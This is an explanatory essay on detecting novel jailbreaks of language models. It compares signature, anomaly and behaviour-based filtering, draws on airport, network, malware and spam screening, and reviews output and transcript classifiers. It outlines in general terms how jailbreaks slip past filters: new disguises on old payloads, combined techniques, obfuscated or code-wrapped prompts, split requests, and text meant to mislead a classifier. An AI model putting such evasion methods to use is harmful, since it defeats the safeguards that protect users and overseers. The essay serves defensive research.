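# Layered, behaviour-based screening for novel jailbreaks

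## Why filters built on known attacks miss new ones

A large language model responds to text with text, and without safeguards it will help with almost anything a user asks. Developers therefore train it to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware or directions for making a weapon, and run separate screening programs, or filters, around it. A jailbreak is an input strategy that gets the model to give the help these safeguards are meant to block. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaks among attacks by the system's own user, separate from the related problem of someone planting instructions in a web page or document for the model to read. The damage a jailbreak can do depends on what the model can access. Kumari, in *Explained*, a press guide from November 2026, contrasts a basic chatbot, where the immediate result is harmful text, with a model that has access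 to a company's databases and software, where the consequences can extend well beyond the text itself.

Some jailbreaks work for only one request, while a universal jailbreak is a single strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Defenders worry far more about universal jailbreaks because whoever finds one can reuse and share it. Definitions vary, however. *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) defines a universal jailbreak as a prefix that works whatever harmful question follows it, while AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* requires consistent success across a wide variety of harmful queries. A claim that testers found no universal jailbreak therefore means little unless readers know which definition the testers used.

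### Refusals inside the model, filters outside it

Developers first train a model on an enormous quantity of text, then tune it on a much smaller set of example answers and human ratings. The model learns to refuse harmful requests in this second stage. NIST describes two ways attackers get around these refusals. One is to create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The other exploits a gap between the two stages that also matters for filters. Because the safety training is much smaller than the general training, some inputs fall outside what it covered but well within what the general training covered, so the model can work out what the user wants but doesn't refuse.

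A model's refusals are part of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, point out that this makes refusals expensive to update, and that once an attacker gets round them, no other defence remains. A filter is a separate program whose verdict doesn't depend on the model's. It can be far smaller than the model it runs beside (they give a range of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters), and its owner can retrain it without changing that model. Piet and colleagues also argue that a separate classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, can catch up with the latest jailbreaks much sooner than a deployed model's safety training, which is often months behind.

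Filters can stand in three places, which Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, use as one axis of their survey. A filter that runs before the model reads only the prompt; if it blocks, nobody pays for generating an answer. A filter that runs during the answer reads the model's internal numerical states, which limits it to people who have access to them, in practice the developer or someone running an open model. A filter that runs after the model reads the answer itself, at the price of some delay. Wang and colleagues also write down what an attacker has to achieve. Call the prompt *P*, the model's response *R* and the harmful objective *G*. Against a filter that reads prompts, a jailbreak succeeds only if

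$$\text{Assess}(P)=\text{allow}\quad\text{and}\quad\text{Judge}(R,G)=\text{true}$$

so the filter has to pass the prompt and the model has to produce something that meets the objective. For a filter that reads answers, *R* replaces *P* in the first condition. Refusals and filter are thus separate layers, each with its own input and its own errors, and the attacker needs both to fail on the same attempt.

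The survey models the attacker as someone who repeatedly refines prompts to find the one most likely to produce an answer that meets *G*. An adaptive adversary is an attacker who observes how the filter responds and changes method to get past it. Piet and colleagues instead assume that the attacker is unaware of the filter or does not try to evade it. This is reasonable for their data, which are largely jailbreaks that people posted on public websites for others to copy, but it means that their detection figures measure a filter's performance under fairly easy conditions.

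### What a threshold trades

Many filters produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the system blocks. At that threshold, the detection rate is the share of harmful cases the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Judging a filter requires both rates, because a filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate.

Suppose a filter scores fifteen requests from 0 to 100. The five harmful ones get 96, 88, 71, 54 and 23. The ten harmless ones get 79, 62, 46, 33, 27, 18, 14, 9, 5 and 2. (The figures are invented.)

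| Block at or above | Harmful requests flagged | Detection rate | Harmless requests flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| 50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 20 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 5 of 10 | 50% |

Moving the threshold from 80 to 50 catches two more attacks and wrongly blocks two users. Moving it from 50 to 20 catches one more attack and wrongly blocks three more users. The hardest case is the harmful request that scored 23, lower than half of the honest traffic. Any threshold low enough to catch it also blocks that half, so only a better scoring method would fix the problem.

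Operators of computer networks have faced this trade-off for decades. NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, an earlier manual from the same institute, says that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms and pay analysts to sort through them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the same choice as a "safety margin". It set the cybersecurity filters for Claude Fable 5 so that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through, and it accepts that this blocks some legitimate work. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in real traffic, so this approach blocks more of them than a table of fifteen requests suggests.

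### Signature, anomaly, behaviour

Filters also differ in what they look for. Suppose a newspaper runs a chatbot that may give readers hints for its prize crossword but must not reveal the solution before the competition closes. Some readers have already got the solution by claiming to work for the paper. Then another reader, who makes no such claim, asks for the solution as part of an innocent-looking writing task.

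Signature detection flags anything that matches a stored pattern from a known attack, so it works only if someone has already caught and recorded that attack. A filter that stores the phrases people have used to pose as staff will pass a new message that contains none of them. The method takes little computation, and the NIST guide rates it as very effective against known threats but largely ineffective against unknown threats, disguised threats and many variants of known ones. For example, a signature that looks for a malicious file named "freepics.exe" does not match "freepics2.exe". Simple signature matching also keeps no record of earlier activity and cannot pair a request with its response, so it misses an attack that arrives in several steps if no single step looks bad.

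Anomaly detection flags activity that departs from a model of what is normal. The newspaper records a few weeks of messages and finds that most are short and mention a clue number. The method's strength is that it flags the long writing task, which stands out from these messages, even though nobody at the newspaper has seen this trick before. But it also flags a teacher who asks the bot for a long poem about crosswords, and it misses a cheat who asks for the solution in one short line with a clue number. The method also needs a clean and complete record of normal use, which is hard to get. In the NIST guide's example, a monthly maintenance job that did not run while the system was learning what is normal sets off an alarm when it later runs. If the record updates itself, an attacker can increase bad activity so slowly that the system comes to treat it as normal.

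Behaviour-based detection judges a request, answer, conversation or account by what it does or would bring about, whatever its form. For the crossword, the filter reads the bot's draft reply and checks whether it would give a reader the solution. The writing task and the cheat's short question fail that check, while the teacher's poem passes. The newspaper needs no list of tricks or record of normal traffic, but it does need a definition of the forbidden outcome and a filter good enough to recognise it. The method fails if either is missing. For example, a filter that checks for crossword solutions won't flag a reply that gives out a subscriber's address. Ming and colleagues see a similar problem in live traffic at Sangfor, the security company whose filter they maintain. Alongside jailbreaks that are new in form, they find requests that are new in content. These use ordinary wording but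 concern a kind of harm that the filter's training never covered, such as help with setting up gambling.

Network engineers often call anomaly detection "behavioural" because its profile records how users and machines normally behave. The term can mislead, since an anomaly detector measures only how unusual something is, and plenty of harmful activity looks normal.

Most jailbreak filters today are classifiers trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text, and it is not obvious which of the three kinds they belong to. They do much more than match strings, and Wang and colleagues credit them with generalising better than fixed rules. But if nearly all the harmful examples use one of a few dozen known disguises, the disguise predicts the label very well, and training will push the classifier to rely on it. Nothing in the training procedure makes the classifier learn to recognise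 harm rather than resemblance to the attacks in its training data. A classifier that has learned to recognise that resemblance is a signature detector that accepts approximate matches. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) makes a similar criticism of existing filters, that limited training data leaves them struggling with techniques that appear later.

### How new is new?

A technique for concealing a request is novel if the data used to train or calibrate the filter doesn't include it. Novelty comes in degrees and depends on the filter, so a method that has circulated on forums for a year can still be novel to a filter that wasn't trained or calibrated on it.

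The mildest degree of novelty is a new wording of a known technique. The attacker changes the sentences but keeps the structure and the kind of pretext. A decent classifier usually still catches the attack, because most of the features it learned to detect are still there. Much of the change in ordinary jailbreak traffic seems to be of this kind. Piet and colleagues found, in data from 2023, that universal jailbreaks evolved slowly. Even so, the share of attacks missed by a filter they left unchanged rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

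A filter can also miss a new combination of known techniques. It may never have encountered them together, and one technique can hide the signs the filter would use to recognise another. Twenty known techniques make 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible triples, far more than anyone is likely to collect examples of by hand. An attacker may therefore have little need to invent new techniques. AI Frontiers reports that research by one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two out of four frontier models, all from combinations of simple techniques that were already public.

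An entirely new technique is the hardest to catch. It leaves none of the familiar traces, so the only evidence in the prompt is the harmful request itself. If the technique hides that request from the filter but the model can still read it, the prompt scores in the same range as those of honest users, as the request that scored 23 did in the table above. According to the NIST guide, evasion generally fails when the detector can process the activity in the same way as the target does. A small filter often can't process a prompt the way a much larger model does. The same kind of gap lets attackers past the model's own refusals, except that here it is between two programs.

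In a small experiment, *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) ran 100 plainly worded harmful prompts through LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, which blocked 72% of them. The researchers then disguised each prompt in three ways, by obscuring the text, wrapping it in program code and using a ready-made template. The same filter blocked a substantially smaller share of the resulting 300 versions. Since the underlying requests were the same, the disguises are the obvious explanation for the drop. The test was narrow, with only one method from each family. All three methods had already been published, but according to the researchers, the filter had not been trained on them. The filter also let through more than a quarter of the undisguised prompts.

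### The disguise and the goal

Every jailbreak has two parts, and that experiment varies one while holding the other fixed. Piet and colleagues describe a malicious prompt as an exploit, the text that gets past the safeguards, joined to a payload, the harmful instruction or question. Ming and colleagues say that many new jailbreaks put familiar intent in an unfamiliar form, which means they combine a new exploit with an old payload.

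The central idea behind behaviour-based screening is that an attacker can freely change the disguise but not the harmful help sought. Somebody who wants working malware can ask for it in many ways, but the attack fails if the exchange doesn't produce it. In the formula above, success likewise depends on *R* and *G*, not on the wording of *P*. Wang and colleagues write that filters that try to read intent rely on the premise that a jailbreak always aims at some malicious output. If this premise holds, a filter that checks for the outcome needs to cover only a short and fairly stable list, while attackers can keep adding to the list of disguises that other filters must recognise.

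This is a hypothesis, and it might fail in three cases. The answer can be disguised as well as the question, so that a filter fails to recognise what it contains. An attacker can split the goal into requests that each seem reasonable and combine the answers elsewhere. And sometimes whether the help is harmful depends on who receives it. Anthropic lists exploit development and penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) among activities where the legitimate and criminal cases differ only in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and the text of the exchange may not include either fact.

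## How airport, network and malware screening moved from known threats to behaviour

Attackers were changing their disguises while keeping the same goals long before chatbots existed. Airport security, network monitoring, antivirus software and spam filtering all began by looking for known threats, and all had to find ways to handle new ones. There is little good evidence that judging behaviour works at airports, where officers had to read intentions from people's faces. It has worked much better against malware, where an analyst can run a suspicious program and watch what it does.

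### Four hiding places

In December 2001, Richard Reid tried to set off explosives hidden in his shoes on a flight from Paris to Miami, but other passengers stopped him. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the US agency that screens air travellers, began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in 2006, according to Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025), and dropped the rule in July 2025. Michigan Public's *Shoes off at the airport?* (2025) reported that Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, credited new technology and "multi layers of screening".

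In the second plot, terrorist cells in Britain planned in 2006 to carry liquid explosives onto flights to the United States and Canada. Police learned of the plan and arrested the plotters before they could act, according to *Aviation Security*, a September 2017 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The TSA responded by limiting the liquids that passengers could take into the cabin and later added machines that check sealed bottles.

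On December 25, 2009, a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to detonate a bomb hidden in his underwear. Walk-through metal detectors detect only metal, so the TSA sped up its purchase of body scanners, which also show non-metallic objects under clothing. *A layered approach to security* (Kair, 2010) gives the number planned for 2010 as 450. Kair, who ran the agency's security operations, concluded that the adversary "will engineer around static defenses".

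Ten months later, attackers hid bombs in printer cartridges and sent them on cargo aircraft, with no passenger involved. An intelligence operation found them. Police at a British airport had examined one of the parcels with dogs and an X-ray machine and at first missed the device. The US government then banned large toner and ink cartridges from passenger flights and stopped air cargo from Yemen and Somalia.

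The shoe rule and the cartridge ban are close to signature detection, since each targets a hiding place that somebody has already used. The body scanner is more general because it shows an object under clothing whether or not anyone has hidden one there before, although it can't detect a parcel in a cargo hold. General checks can also make specific rules unnecessary. The TSA now relies on its other layers to detect threats hidden in shoes, and in 2011 it began letting passengers it rated as low-risk keep their shoes on in a faster lane.

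Checkpoint screening stopped none of these four plots. Two attackers got their devices onto the aircraft, and police or intelligence services uncovered the other two plots. This record helps explain why the TSA wanted checks that used different information from the checkpoint's. It isn't a fair measure of what checkpoints achieve, because it leaves out anyone who gave up on a plan after looking at the security.

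### From objects to intentions

The agency calls its approach "layers of security". Before a passenger arrives, a computer system compares names with government watch lists and sorts travellers into high, low and unknown risk. At the airport, machines scan bodies and bags, staff swab hands and luggage for traces of explosives, and dogs sniff for them. Behaviour detection officers watch the queue, and armed marshals travel on some flights. Kair argued that each layer could stop an attack alone and that in combination their value is "multiplied". That is true only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. A distracted screener, for example, can miss what both the X-ray machine and the body scanner show.

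The TSA's behaviour officers were meant to catch threats that nobody had listed. Pistole (2013), then head of the TSA, told Congress in *Statement of Administrator John S. Pistole* that terrorists had used shoes, underwear, liquids and toner cartridges, and that the only constant was the attacker's malicious intent. An officer who looks for intent therefore doesn't need to know what the next device will be.

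The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, also recommended behaviour analysis as a complement to searching for objects in *Behavior Analysis in Aviation Security* (2016), partly because officers can use it anywhere in an airport and on staff as well as passengers. IATA acknowledged that regulators and the industry still debated the benefit. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, went further in *Behavioural Detection as a Security Measure* (2018), saying that the method doesn't depend on what new products might threaten aviation. Philip Baum, a security trainer interviewed in Tedeschi's *The Trouble With Airport Security*, thought that screeners shouldn't search for prohibited items at all. He said that a pair of scissors is no danger if its owner doesn't mean to use it as a weapon, and that anyone can buy a glass bottle in duty-free and break it.

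The same argument supports screening jailbreaks by their goal. But nobody can see an intention, so the TSA's programme assumed that someone planning an attack feels afraid, that the fear shows, that an officer notices it in a busy queue, and that it looks different from the fear of a person who is late or hates flying.

### What the evidence on behaviour officers showed

The programme was called Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, or SPOT. Its officers worked in pairs and typically watched each passenger for less than 30 seconds. They were trained to look for 94 signs of stress, fear or deception, and added up points for the signs they saw. A passenger who reached one threshold got a search and a casual conversation, which took 13 minutes on average. If the score then passed a second threshold, or the officers found something such as a forged document, they called the police.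 The TSA called this behaviour detection, but it was a kind of anomaly detection, because the procedures required officers to look for behaviour that departed from the normal conditions around them.

By 2012 the TSA had about 3,000 of these officers at 176 airports and had spent roughly $900 million on the programme. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013) examined whether the method worked. The auditors began with four reviews of earlier research, covering more than 400 studies from 60 years. People who judged from behaviour whether someone was lying were right 54% of the time, about the same as or slightly better than guessing. One review found no difference in accuracy between people with training in fields such as law enforcement and people without it.

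GAO also described a small study of a similar programme at an airport abroad. Passengers whom officers picked for their behaviour were more likely to be sent for further questioning than passengers picked at random. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the passengers picked for their behaviour with others who had similar physical attributes. The researchers concluded that the first result was due more to profiling than to observing behaviour.

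The main evidence for the programme was a 2011 study from the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department. At 43 airports, officers screened 23,265 passengers selected by SPOT's methods and 71,589 selected at random. The study counted a passenger as "high-risk" if, for example, officers found forged documents or a serious prohibited item, or if the police made an arrest. SPOT was between 4 and 52 times better than random selection at identifying high-risk passengers, depending on the measure. Pistole cited a figure of nine times.

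GAO found several problems with this comparison:

- The officers knew which passengers they had picked at random, so they may have searched them less carefully.
- Local managers decided when and where to use random selection. The study collected 61% of its random cases between July and September 2010, against 33% of its SPOT cases, so the two groups may have contained different kinds of traveller.
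- Some officers made up their own version of random selection. At one airport they called out a number that came to mind, such as seven, and took the seventh passenger.

The scoring also favoured SPOT on arrests. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a passenger needed 10 points for a search and 15 for a call to the police. A passenger selected for behaviour started the search with at least 10 points and needed at most 5 more, while one selected at random might start with none and need all 15. Since an arrest required a call to the police, the first group would have more arrests even if both groups were equally law-abiding. Every randomly selected passenger who was arrested had forged documents or a prohibited or illegal item, while most SPOT arrests were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants or public drunkenness.

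The 2011 study also reported that 14 of 41 behavioural signs were associated with high-risk results. When GAO repeated the analysis on the full set of records, it found 18 such signs, but also 20 that were more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. GAO considered the underlying records unreliable, so neither count is strong evidence. Officers also didn't seem to apply the signs consistently. Over two years, their referrals ranged from 0 to 26 per 160 hours worked, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed said colleagues could interpret some of the signs differently.

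At the 49 airports where GAO counted outcomes, officers sent about 61,000 passengers for extra screening in two years. They referred about 8,700 to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those first selected. The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, undeclared currency and immigration offences. The Washington Times (2013) reported that Pistole acknowledged the programme had not identified a terrorist who threatened aviation in seven years. This alone doesn't show that the programme failed, since there may have been no terrorist to find. But its supporters had to rely on arrests for other crimes as evidence that it worked, although a method that finds drug smugglers may not find bombers.

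Pistole responded for the TSA that officers looked for high-risk behaviour, not lies, so research on lie detection was only partly relevant. He also said that GAO had ignored relevant unpublished studies. GAO replied that it had reviewed the research the department supplied, including a classified survey, and that some of the published studies involved high-stakes situations, such as police interviews with a murderer. It added that the programme's purpose, as stated in the TSA's own strategic plan, was to find people who intended to do harm.

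Pistole's better argument was about efficiency. A referral led only to a closer search, and he estimated that random selection would have needed over 50,000 more searches to get the same results. A first check that takes little effort is worth having if it chooses better than chance, even if it isn't very accurate. But the evidence that SPOT beat chance came from the 2011 study, whose flaws mostly affect this comparison. GAO therefore concluded only that the available evidence did not show that the method worked, and that the records were too unreliable to show that it failed.

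The TSA later cut the programme's funding and reduced its list to 36 signs, for which it cited 178 sources. GAO's *Aviation Security* (July 2017) checked every source. It classed 137 as news articles, opinion pieces, presentations and similar material, and another 21 as publications that mentioned research but presented none. Of the 20 original studies, 5 fell short of accepted research standards and 12 weren't relevant to the signs the TSA cited them for. That left 3 usable sources, which supported 8 of the 36 signs. The TSA had already begun moving its behaviour officers into ordinary screening jobs in the summer of 2016.

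### Checkpoints that missed known weapons

Searching for objects also did poorly in tests. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (June 2015) that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, or 95%. Officials confirmed the figures to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). The government has never published them, and Roth (2016), the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, told Congress that the specific results were secret, though he called them "troubling and disappointing".

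Roth described the testers as auditors "with no specialized training or skill" who concealed the items in various ways (Naylor, 2015). In written testimony from 2015, he blamed the technology, the procedures and human error, and said his team had found "layers of security simply missing". When the inspector general's office tested 20 airports again, it found the same three kinds of failure, according to *Testimony of Deputy Assistant* (2019). An ABC News source put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%, according to *TSA Airport Checks Are ‘Disturbingly’ Bad at Spotting Weapons* (Bach, 2017).

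These results don't strengthen the case for watching behaviour. The auditors carried the kinds of item the checkpoint was built to find, so the failures were in detecting known threats. The audits were also a weak test of behaviour officers, because an auditor on an authorised assignment has little reason to be afraid.

GAO reported in September 2017 that screeners did worse when an independent contractor ran the TSA's covert tests than when local TSA staff ran the same tests at the same airports. The scores from 2015 therefore probably overstated how well screeners performed. The TSA had no data on the effectiveness of behaviour detection or air marshals.

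### Watching for unusual activity on computers

Computer security took up anomaly detection well before airports did. In *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, Dorothy Denning (1987) observed that most systems have security flaws and that finding and fixing them all isn't feasible. She proposed that software look for abnormal use instead, hypothesizing that someone exploiting a flaw will use the system differently from its ordinary users.

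In her model, the computer keeps a record of each action, including who did it and what they did it to. The monitor builds statistical profiles from these records and compares new activity with them. One of her tests uses the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a measurement such as failed logins, and treats a new value $x$ as abnormal if

$$|x-\mu| > d\,\sigma$$

where the operator chooses $d$. For example, if an account averages two failed logins a week with a standard deviation of one, and $d$ is 4, the monitor raises an alarm at seven. The test doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. Whatever their distribution, at most $1/d^2$ of ordinary values fall outside the limits, which is 6.25% when $d$ is 4. On a system that takes thousands of measurements a day, a rate anywhere near that maximum would be far too many alarms.

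Denning raised the main difficulty herself. She listed as an open question whether a monitor could distinguish anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies.

Later researchers applied the idea to individual programs. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest et al., 1996) recorded the short sequences of requests that a program makes to the operating system in normal use, and treated unfamiliar sequences as a sign of attack. *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems* (Wagner and Soto, 2002) then showed that an attacker can defeat this kind of monitor by adding harmless requests that make the whole sequence look normal but don't stop the attack from working.

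### Running the program to see what it does

Early antivirus programs searched files for strings of bytes from known viruses. Virus writers responded with code that encrypts itself differently in each copy, so that two copies share few bytes. In *Static Analysis of Executables to Detect Malicious Patterns*, Christodorescu and Jha (2003) got known viruses past three commercial scanners by making simple changes, such as inserting instructions that do nothing.

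None of these changes affects what the virus does once it runs. Antivirus companies therefore began to run suspicious programs in an emulator, a simulated computer. At first they did this only so that the virus would decrypt itself and match the old signatures. Analysts later used isolated machines, called sandboxes, to record which files a program changed, which settings it altered and which other computers it contacted. A program that encrypts a user's documents and then demands payment is ransomware, however its code is written.

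This detection is fully behaviour-based because the verdict depends on the harm itself. It has been far more useful than watching passengers for nerves, but it has limits. Running a program takes longer than scanning it. A single run shows only what the program did on that occasion, and some malware checks whether it is in a sandbox or waits hours before acting. The action can also be ambiguous, since backup software encrypts many files too. For these reasons, antivirus products generally still use signatures as well.

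### Spam as a game

Attackers' reactions were hard to ignore in spam filtering, because spammers send huge numbers of messages and can quickly see which ones get through. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004) argued that standard machine learning wrongly assumes that the data is independent of the classifier, when in fact spammers rewrite their messages in response to it.

They described the situation as a game. Suppose the spammer starts with a message $x$ and can change each of its features, such as the presence of a word, at some cost $W_i$. The spammer looks for the cheapest altered message $x'$ that the filter $C$ will accept:

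$$\min_{x'}\sum_i W_i(x_i,x'_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad C(x')=\text{legitimate}$$

and sends it if the cost is lower than the value of getting through. Take an invented case in which the filter blocks anything that scores 5 or more and a spam message scores 9. Each innocent word that the spammer adds lowers the score by 1.5 but makes the sales pitch less effective, at a cost of one unit. Three words bring the score down to 4.5. The disguise is worth using if a delivered message earns more than three units, and otherwise the spammer does better to give up.

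The filter can account for this by estimating, when a message looks innocent, how likely it is that a spammer with those costs would have produced it by disguising a spam message. In the experiments, this filter greatly outperformed one trained in the standard way against the same adversary. However, the model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and payoffs, while designers of real filters have to guess at them. It also doesn't protect against a spammer who finds a kind of change that the designers left out of the model.

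### Why anomaly detection seldom left the laboratory

By 2010 researchers had published many papers on anomaly detection for networks, often with excellent results, yet few organisations relied on it. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) tried to explain why. They argued mainly that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to what it has seen before than at finding new things. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector has only normal traffic to learn from, so its examples have to cover nearly everything normal.

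Network traffic makes that very hard. Its volume and mix of programs vary widely from hour to hour, so harmless oddities occur all the time. Errors also do more harm than they do in a shop's book recommendations, because each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage. Since attacks are a tiny share of traffic, even a low false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones, as Axelsson had shown a decade earlier.

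Sommer and Paxson were also sceptical of the published results. Organisations rarely share their traffic, because it contains private information, so many researchers tested their detectors on the same public datasets from the late 1990s, which came from simulated networks. A detector can do well on such data by picking up quirks of the simulation. Even when it works as intended, it reports only that something is unusual, and the operator still has to work out whether it matters, a problem Sommer and Paxson called the semantic gap. TSA officers had much the same problem when they noticed a passenger sweating and had to judge whether it indicated a threat.

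"Outside the Closed World" (2010) leaves room for machine learning in security, but it advises researchers to choose a narrow, well-defined kind of attack and to find out why a detector works, not only how often. Classifiers have improved greatly since then, but better statistics alone can't close the semantic gap between flagging unusual activity and knowing whether it is an attack.

### What carries over to text filters

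Attackers study fixed rules in all of these fields, and they can do it more easily with a chatbot than at an airport. Baum complained that travellers know the screening process in advance and can plan their way around it. But a bomber who fails at a checkpoint probably goes to prison, whereas someone testing a text filter may lose only an account and can often try again within seconds. Kair's remedy was to make screening unpredictable, which may slow such study, but an attacker with unlimited attempts can average out the randomness.

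Hiding an attack can also make it less effective. *Deterrence, Hardening and Displacement* (2017), a set of workshop slides on aviation security, gives the underwear bomb as an example of defences pushing an attacker towards a method that is harder to detect but less reliable. According to the slides, though, attacks on aviation are too rare to measure such effects properly. The spam model explicitly includes the same trade-off. Jailbreaks may involve a similar one, since a model can give worse answers to heavily disguised requests. A filter that misses some jailbreaks can therefore still be useful if the disguises that get past it also make the model's answers worse.

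The airport evidence on reading people applies much less to jailbreak screening. A behaviour officer has to guess from someone's manner what that person may do hours later, whereas an output filter checks the model's answer itself before the user receives any of it. The filter is closer to a malware sandbox, but it has an advantage because malware can behave well in the sandbox and badly afterwards, while the answer the filter checks is the same text the user will get. Checking answers also narrows the semantic gap, because a reviewer can read the exchange to work out why the filter raised an alarm.

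That advantage applies only to judging the model's output. A filter meant to infer from someone's wording whether they intend harm has the same problem as the airport officer watching the queue. A novelist and a poisoner may ask the same question about a toxin, and a nervous tone could well come from the novelist.

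## Judging the request and the answer together

If neither the novelist nor the poisoner should get an answer, a filter only has to recognise that answer, not tell the two people apart. Its developers therefore define what the model must not provide, and train a classifier on that definition rather than on a list of attacks. How well this works depends a good deal on which text the classifier reads, because harm that is obvious from the prompt and answer together can be impossible to see in either one alone.

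### One forbidden subject

In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked whether jailbreaks are easier to stop when a model has to refuse only one thing, in this case help with making a bomb. They counted an answer as harmful only if it gave accurate, specific details well beyond an encyclopedia entry, enough for a middle-school student to build a lethal device. They used human judges instead of an automatic grader because a defence could use the grader as its filter and get a meaningless perfect score.

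The researchers tested models with ordinary safety training, models they had fine-tuned to refuse 3,725 recorded attacks, and five existing classifiers. Each defence failed against at least one kind of attack. The fine-tuned models resisted automated attacks resembling those in their training, but manual testing showed that all three versions still gave help with one type of bomb.

The researchers' own defence was a transcript classifier, a large model that reads the prompt and the answer together. It works through a written checklist and blocks the answer if any item is positive or if the classifier's reasoning departs from the expected format. To compare classifiers, they measured the share of harmless requests each would have to refuse in order to catch every successful jailbreak, and they called a classifier broken if that share exceeded 5%. Against four of the five kinds of attack, the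 new classifier had to refuse 0.12% of harmless requests. The fifth was a collection of 321 known jailbreaks, and one of them got through. Because the classifier gives a yes or no instead of a score, it had no threshold that could be lowered to catch that jailbreak without refusing every request.

The new classifier's good results seem to have depended at least as much on the ability of its underlying model as on reading the prompt and answer together. In the same comparison, two versions of LlamaGuard-2 also read both, but each broke under four of the five attacks. Another classifier read only the answers but ran on GPT-4o, the large model which the new classifier also uses. It held up against three of the four attacks it faced and failed completely against the other, in which the answer contained text meant to mislead the classifier.

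### From written rules to training examples

A month later, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described in *Constitutional Classifiers* a system Anthropic had built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They focused on universal jailbreaks, which they defined as strategies that reliably get highly detailed harmful information on the vast majority of queries in a domain. They reasoned that a non-expert needs help with many steps and can't tell whether any particular answer is right, so a jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use.

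The process begins with a constitution, a set of rules written in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons forbids help with obtaining, producing or delivering the chemicals that an international treaty restricts most tightly, and with getting around the controls on them. A second list says what is allowed, such as explaining household chemicals or school chemistry. The classifier covers only chemical weapons, so its training examples label everything else as harmless. The second list therefore also includes making counterfeit money and hacking into a hospital, which other safeguards have to deal with.

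The list of permitted subjects helps catch attacks as well as avoid false alarms. Sharma and colleagues found that training classifiers with the list improved robustness by over 40% compared with training without it. This is probably because a classifier that confuses ordinary chemistry with the forbidden kind needs a higher threshold, which lets more attacks through.

Next, a model that hasn't been trained to refuse writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The developers don't need to collect real attacks at this stage, and if a new kind of harm becomes a concern, they can change the rules and generate a new set of examples.

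The developers then vary the form of the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, putting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and combining several of these changes. The known jailbreaks are used here to train the classifier to judge content, rather than as signatures to match. If harmless examples are disguised in the same ways as harmful ones, the classifier can't use the disguise as a shortcut and has to rely on the content. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of disguise generally improved the classifiers. Finally, they added a pool of harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms.

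### A classifier at each end

These examples train two classifiers. The input classifier checks whether the prompt asks for something the rules forbid. It also blocks any attempt, whatever its purpose, to set up a code with the model or otherwise make the answer unintelligible without the prompt. This rule is meant to protect the output classifier, which never sees the prompt.

The output classifier has to work quickly because users see an answer while the model is still writing it. After each token, which is a word or part of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the system stops the answer there. In training, the classifier gets one label $y$ for the whole answer and learns to predict it from every partial answer $t_{1:T'}$, by minimising

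$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\;p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The first term is the standard next-token prediction loss, weighted by $\lambda$, and it makes the classifier less likely to overfit the labels. The sum penalises each estimate according to how far it is from the label.

At the start of training, $p$ is simply the classifier's score at the latest token. The developers then shift gradually to the highest score so far:

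$$p(y=1\mid t_{1:T'})=\max_{\tau\le T'}\sigma(z_\tau)$$

where $z_\tau$ is the raw score at token $\tau$ and $\sigma$ converts it to a number between 0 and 1. This matches what happens in use, since the system can't take back a decision to stop. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a harmless answer scores 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 on four successive tokens. Under the first method, the mistake at the second token counts once. Under the second method, it also counts at the third and fourth tokens, because the maximum stays at 0.9. The classifier therefore learns to avoid brief false alarms that would cut off a good answer.

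An answer can also reveal harmful content before the classifier stops it. Sharma and colleagues tested this on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts by cutting each one off at the point where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17%), the part the user would already have seen was harmful.

### What the tests in 2025 found

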